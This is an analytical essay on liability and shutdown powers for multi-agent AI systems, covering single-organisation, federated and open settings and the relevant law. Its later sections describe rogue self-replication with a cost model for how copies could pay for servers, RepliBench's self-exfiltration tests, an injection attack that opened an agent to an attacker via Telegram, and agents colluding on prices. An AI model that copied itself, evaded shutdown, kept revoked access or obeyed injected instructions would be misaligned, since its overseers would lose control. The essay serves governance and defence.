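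Kolt proposes technical and legal infrastructure built around three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that agents would take account of people other than their user, which matters, for example, when one company's agents negotiate on both sides of a sale. Visibility would come from agent identifiers, real-time surveillance, activity logs and more access for outside auditors. AI agents are easier to make visible than human ones because they can record everything they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on an employee. Liability would make the people and companies behind unsafe agents pay for the harm.

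### Can the company that runs the agents answer for all of them?

The simplest reply to Kolt's worries is to hold the company liable for any harm its agents do, because it chose to run them. It then doesn't matter whether an agent fears punishment or whether the company runs one agent or 1,111, and nobody has to find the sub-agent that made the decisive mistake. Kolt cites a supporting principle from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

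Agency law could backfire if applied carelessly, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing often depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could then escape liability by failing to control their AI programs. A company that had lost track of its sub-agents would be less likely to be held liable than one that had kept a record of them.

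Another rule in the Restatement avoids this by making a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Setting no limit on how many others an agent can start could count as negligent supervision. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Courts could reduce the difficulty by asking only whether the company should have foreseen that kind of harm, not the chain of sub-agents that led to it.

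Agency law holds an agent with special skills to a higher standard of care, which suggests a higher standard for AI agents built for one field. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money, whose agents would be less safe.

How well does the company-pays rule work when several companies are involved? Suppose that on 1 March the hosting company's agent asks an IT supplier's agent to replace the old servers on 3 July. The supplier's agent starts a sub-agent, which passes the job to an installation firm's agent and writes the date as 03-07. The installer's agent reads this as 7 March and switches the old servers off on that day. A clinic cannot open its records and loses 20,000 dollars. (Reid and colleagues use the same kind of ambiguous date in an example about a coffee order.)

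Each company can answer for its own agents, but that doesn't determine who owes the clinic $20,000. Each of the three companies deployed an agent that contributed to the outcome, and each agent read dates the way its company usually does.

Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The supplier could have required dates with the month written out. The installer could have asked for confirmation before switching off a machine in use. The hosting company could have blocked the command, because it owned the servers. The party that could have prevented the harm most easily may not be the one with the most money. A court could apply Kolt's test, but the clinic might wait years for the result.

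It would be quicker for the hosting company to pay the clinic and recover the money from the supplier, which would then recover it from the installer. This copies the Restatement's rule for subagents, with a company in each role that the law requires a person to fill. If the installer can pay only 5,000 dollars, the supplier loses the other 15,000, so it has a reason to choose installers carefully. The companies have to agree on this in their contracts before anything goes wrong, and they need records showing which company's agent did what.

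The reply therefore works for a chain of known companies with money and contracts, but not if the others can't identify who owns the last agent in the chain. Even where it works, it determines who pays but doesn't give anyone the power to stop the installer's agent on 7 March.

### Who can stop an agent?

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority.

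| | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install an enforcement point | The organisation, in front of any of its systems | Each organisation for its own agents and systems; the shared platform for whatever passes through it | Each organisation, for its own agents and systems only |
| Revoke authority | The organisation | Each organisation, for authority it granted; the platform can suspend members | Each organisation, for authority it granted, though others may not hear of it |
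| Order a shutdown | The organisation, for every agent | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform can exclude the others or pause all trading | Each organisation for its own agents; nobody for the rest |

#### One organisation

As long as the hosting company's agents only compare prices and draft orders on its own systems, the company can do everything in the first column. It can put an enforcement point in front of its bank account, cancel a sub-agent's credentials and stop the whole tree of agents. Reid and colleagues still count this as one organisation's system if the company rents the agents from a vendor, because the company and the vendor are jointly deploying the same agent.

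A company can easily believe it is in this tier when it isn't. For example, a customer-service system designed for human callers leaves the tier as soon as a customer has an agent call instead. The company then has an agent in its system that it doesn't control and probably never tested against.

#### Several organisations under shared rules

Suppose the agent now negotiates with sellers' agents in an online marketplace. In a case like this described by Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its agent to spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware instead of 10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiation, which lasts several days. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and agrees to a price above 10,000 dollars.

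The company can revoke the agent's authority immediately, but it can't cancel the deal by itself. The seller may already have shipped the servers or promised them to its own subcontractors. The company can then only use the marketplace's dispute process, which works at human speed.

The company could have prevented this on its own with an enforcement point that checked every commitment against the current limit before it left the company's systems. The marketplace can add protections that no member could impose on the others. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before they commit, and that deals become final only after a waiting period. With a one-day wait, an employee who noticed the mistake that afternoon could still have cancelled the deal. The marketplace cannot detect the mistake unless the company tells it about the lower limit.

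The marketplace has to enforce some rules itself because its members profit from breaking them. If sellers' agents learn to keep prices high by matching each other's increases, the sellers earn more at the buyers' expense. A seller that installed strict controls alone would lose this extra profit while its competitors kept theirs. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared agreement to require such controls, and the marketplace to watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents responsible.

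Shared rules also make it possible to reconstruct what happened. Each member can sign the record of its own agents' actions, and the marketplace can combine these records in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature stops a company from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the account is true.

#### No common authority

Suppose one of the buying agent's sub-agents finds a product-comparison tool in a public directory outside the marketplace. The tool favours one seller and secretly keeps the data it receives. Reid and colleagues use this tool as a hypothetical example of a service that no review board could remove. The hosting company can block the tool only for its own agents.

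Agents increasingly write the tools that agents use. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK AI Security Institute on tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

Revocation is weaker here too, because a company that cancels a credential has no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept it. Short expiry times help, but they work badly for agents that run for months. There is also no service that issues identities to agents in the way that Let's Encrypt, which solved a comparable problem for the web, issues free certificates to websites. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 90 agents.

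Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms would take several operators acting together. Reid and colleagues point out that stock exchanges already pause trading in a crash and that computer-security teams already coordinate their responses to attacks. No standards body has brought the operators of agents together in this way. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everybody's agents and interrupted honest businesses, and an operator that expects to be sued for a false alarm will probably wait too long to act.

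A company in an open environment can still restrict its agents to narrow tasks with few possible actions and treat every outside message as potentially hostile. Or it can give its agents more freedom and have them deal mainly with agents that follow the same voluntary standards for identity and reputation. For buying servers, restricting the agents seems clearly better, because the company loses little by ignoring unknown sellers.

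An attacker can put an agent in an open environment without its owner deciding to. Reid and colleagues describe how the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker over Telegram. This is a counterexample to their claim that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment. A company should therefore judge its tier by what its agents can reach, and use its enforcement point to block connections it hasn't approved.

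### A population that copies itself

Suppose the sub-agent that left the marketplace rents a server elsewhere and installs a copy of itself there, and the copy does the same. Reid and colleagues call this rogue replication: agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, so the population persists after its task ends. The copies' actions may still be traceable to the hosting company, but nobody oversees them.

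The report says this is at the edge of what a deploying organisation can control. The organisation can cap the number of agents, their computing resources and their total spending, and require human approval to exceed those limits. It can also choose a model that isn't capable enough to replicate on its own, but Reid and colleagues leave determining that capability threshold mainly to the leading AI developers and safety researchers.

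All these measures work best before any copy gets away. Suppose the company's spending cap lets the agents take at most 300 dollars with them. If each copy pays 48 dollars a day for a server and earns 40 by doing odd jobs online, it loses 8 dollars a day. One copy could run for about 37 days on the 300 dollars, and ten copies sharing it could run for less than four. If each copy earned 60 dollars a day, the population could cover its server bills and eventually grow, and the company's cap would no longer restrict it.

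Once copies are running elsewhere, the company can cancel every credential it gave them, warn the server's owner and share what it knows with other companies, but it cannot switch off a machine it doesn't own. A server company can close the account, and if the copies depend on a commercial model, its developer can refuse their requests once it recognises them. A developer can't cut off copies this way if they run on a model anyone can download.

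The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (April 2025) tested whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Its 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining resources, copying a model out of a protected system, starting it on new machines and keeping it running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine on the hardest tasks alone. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models it tested were not yet a credible threat.

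Those results are 18 months old. METR's measurements, reproduced by Reid and colleagues, show that newer models can complete much longer software tasks, so *RepliBench*'s reassuring conclusion may no longer hold. The more recent OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows agents keeping access they should have lost, which is one part of replication, but it does not show a population of agents paying for its own computers.

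### What laws and official frameworks require

Singapore's framework is the official text that deals most directly with agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the responsible ministry's statement, presents the IMDA framework of January 2026 as guidance for organisations. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers both agents a company builds and agents it gets from others. In the servers example, the hosting company couldn't avoid responsibility for its buying agent on the grounds that a vendor had supplied it.

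IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds recommended practices and case studies, including some on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. The framework is voluntary, so it cannot give one company the power to stop another's agents.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Kolt cites its requirements for human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after a product is on sale, but these apply mainly to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. An agent that buys servers would probably fall outside that class. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

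The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no rule specifically about agents that start other agents, but it does place duties on anyone who substantially modifies certain AI systems, and these could be relevant. If an agent acquires a sub-agent with tools that nobody has assessed, a regulator would have to decide whether this is a substantial modification and, if so, which company made it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has offered a voluntary framework for managing AI risks since 2023. The framework doesn't cover who may shut down a sub-agent or revoke its authority. NIST has also begun work on standards and identity for agents. Reid and colleagues cite NIST's guidance to support testing a system with deliberate faults.

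Private standards are sometimes more specific. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies to log the full chain of agents' actions, according to Reid and colleagues. The requirement binds only companies that adopt the standard or promise a customer to meet it. Reid and colleagues' report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the Australian government to anything.

This leaves much of the detail to contracts. Before the hosting company lets its agent into the marketplace, it needs terms specifying who may freeze an order and how quickly, whether the freeze also covers sub-agents, and who pays if the freeze was a mistake.
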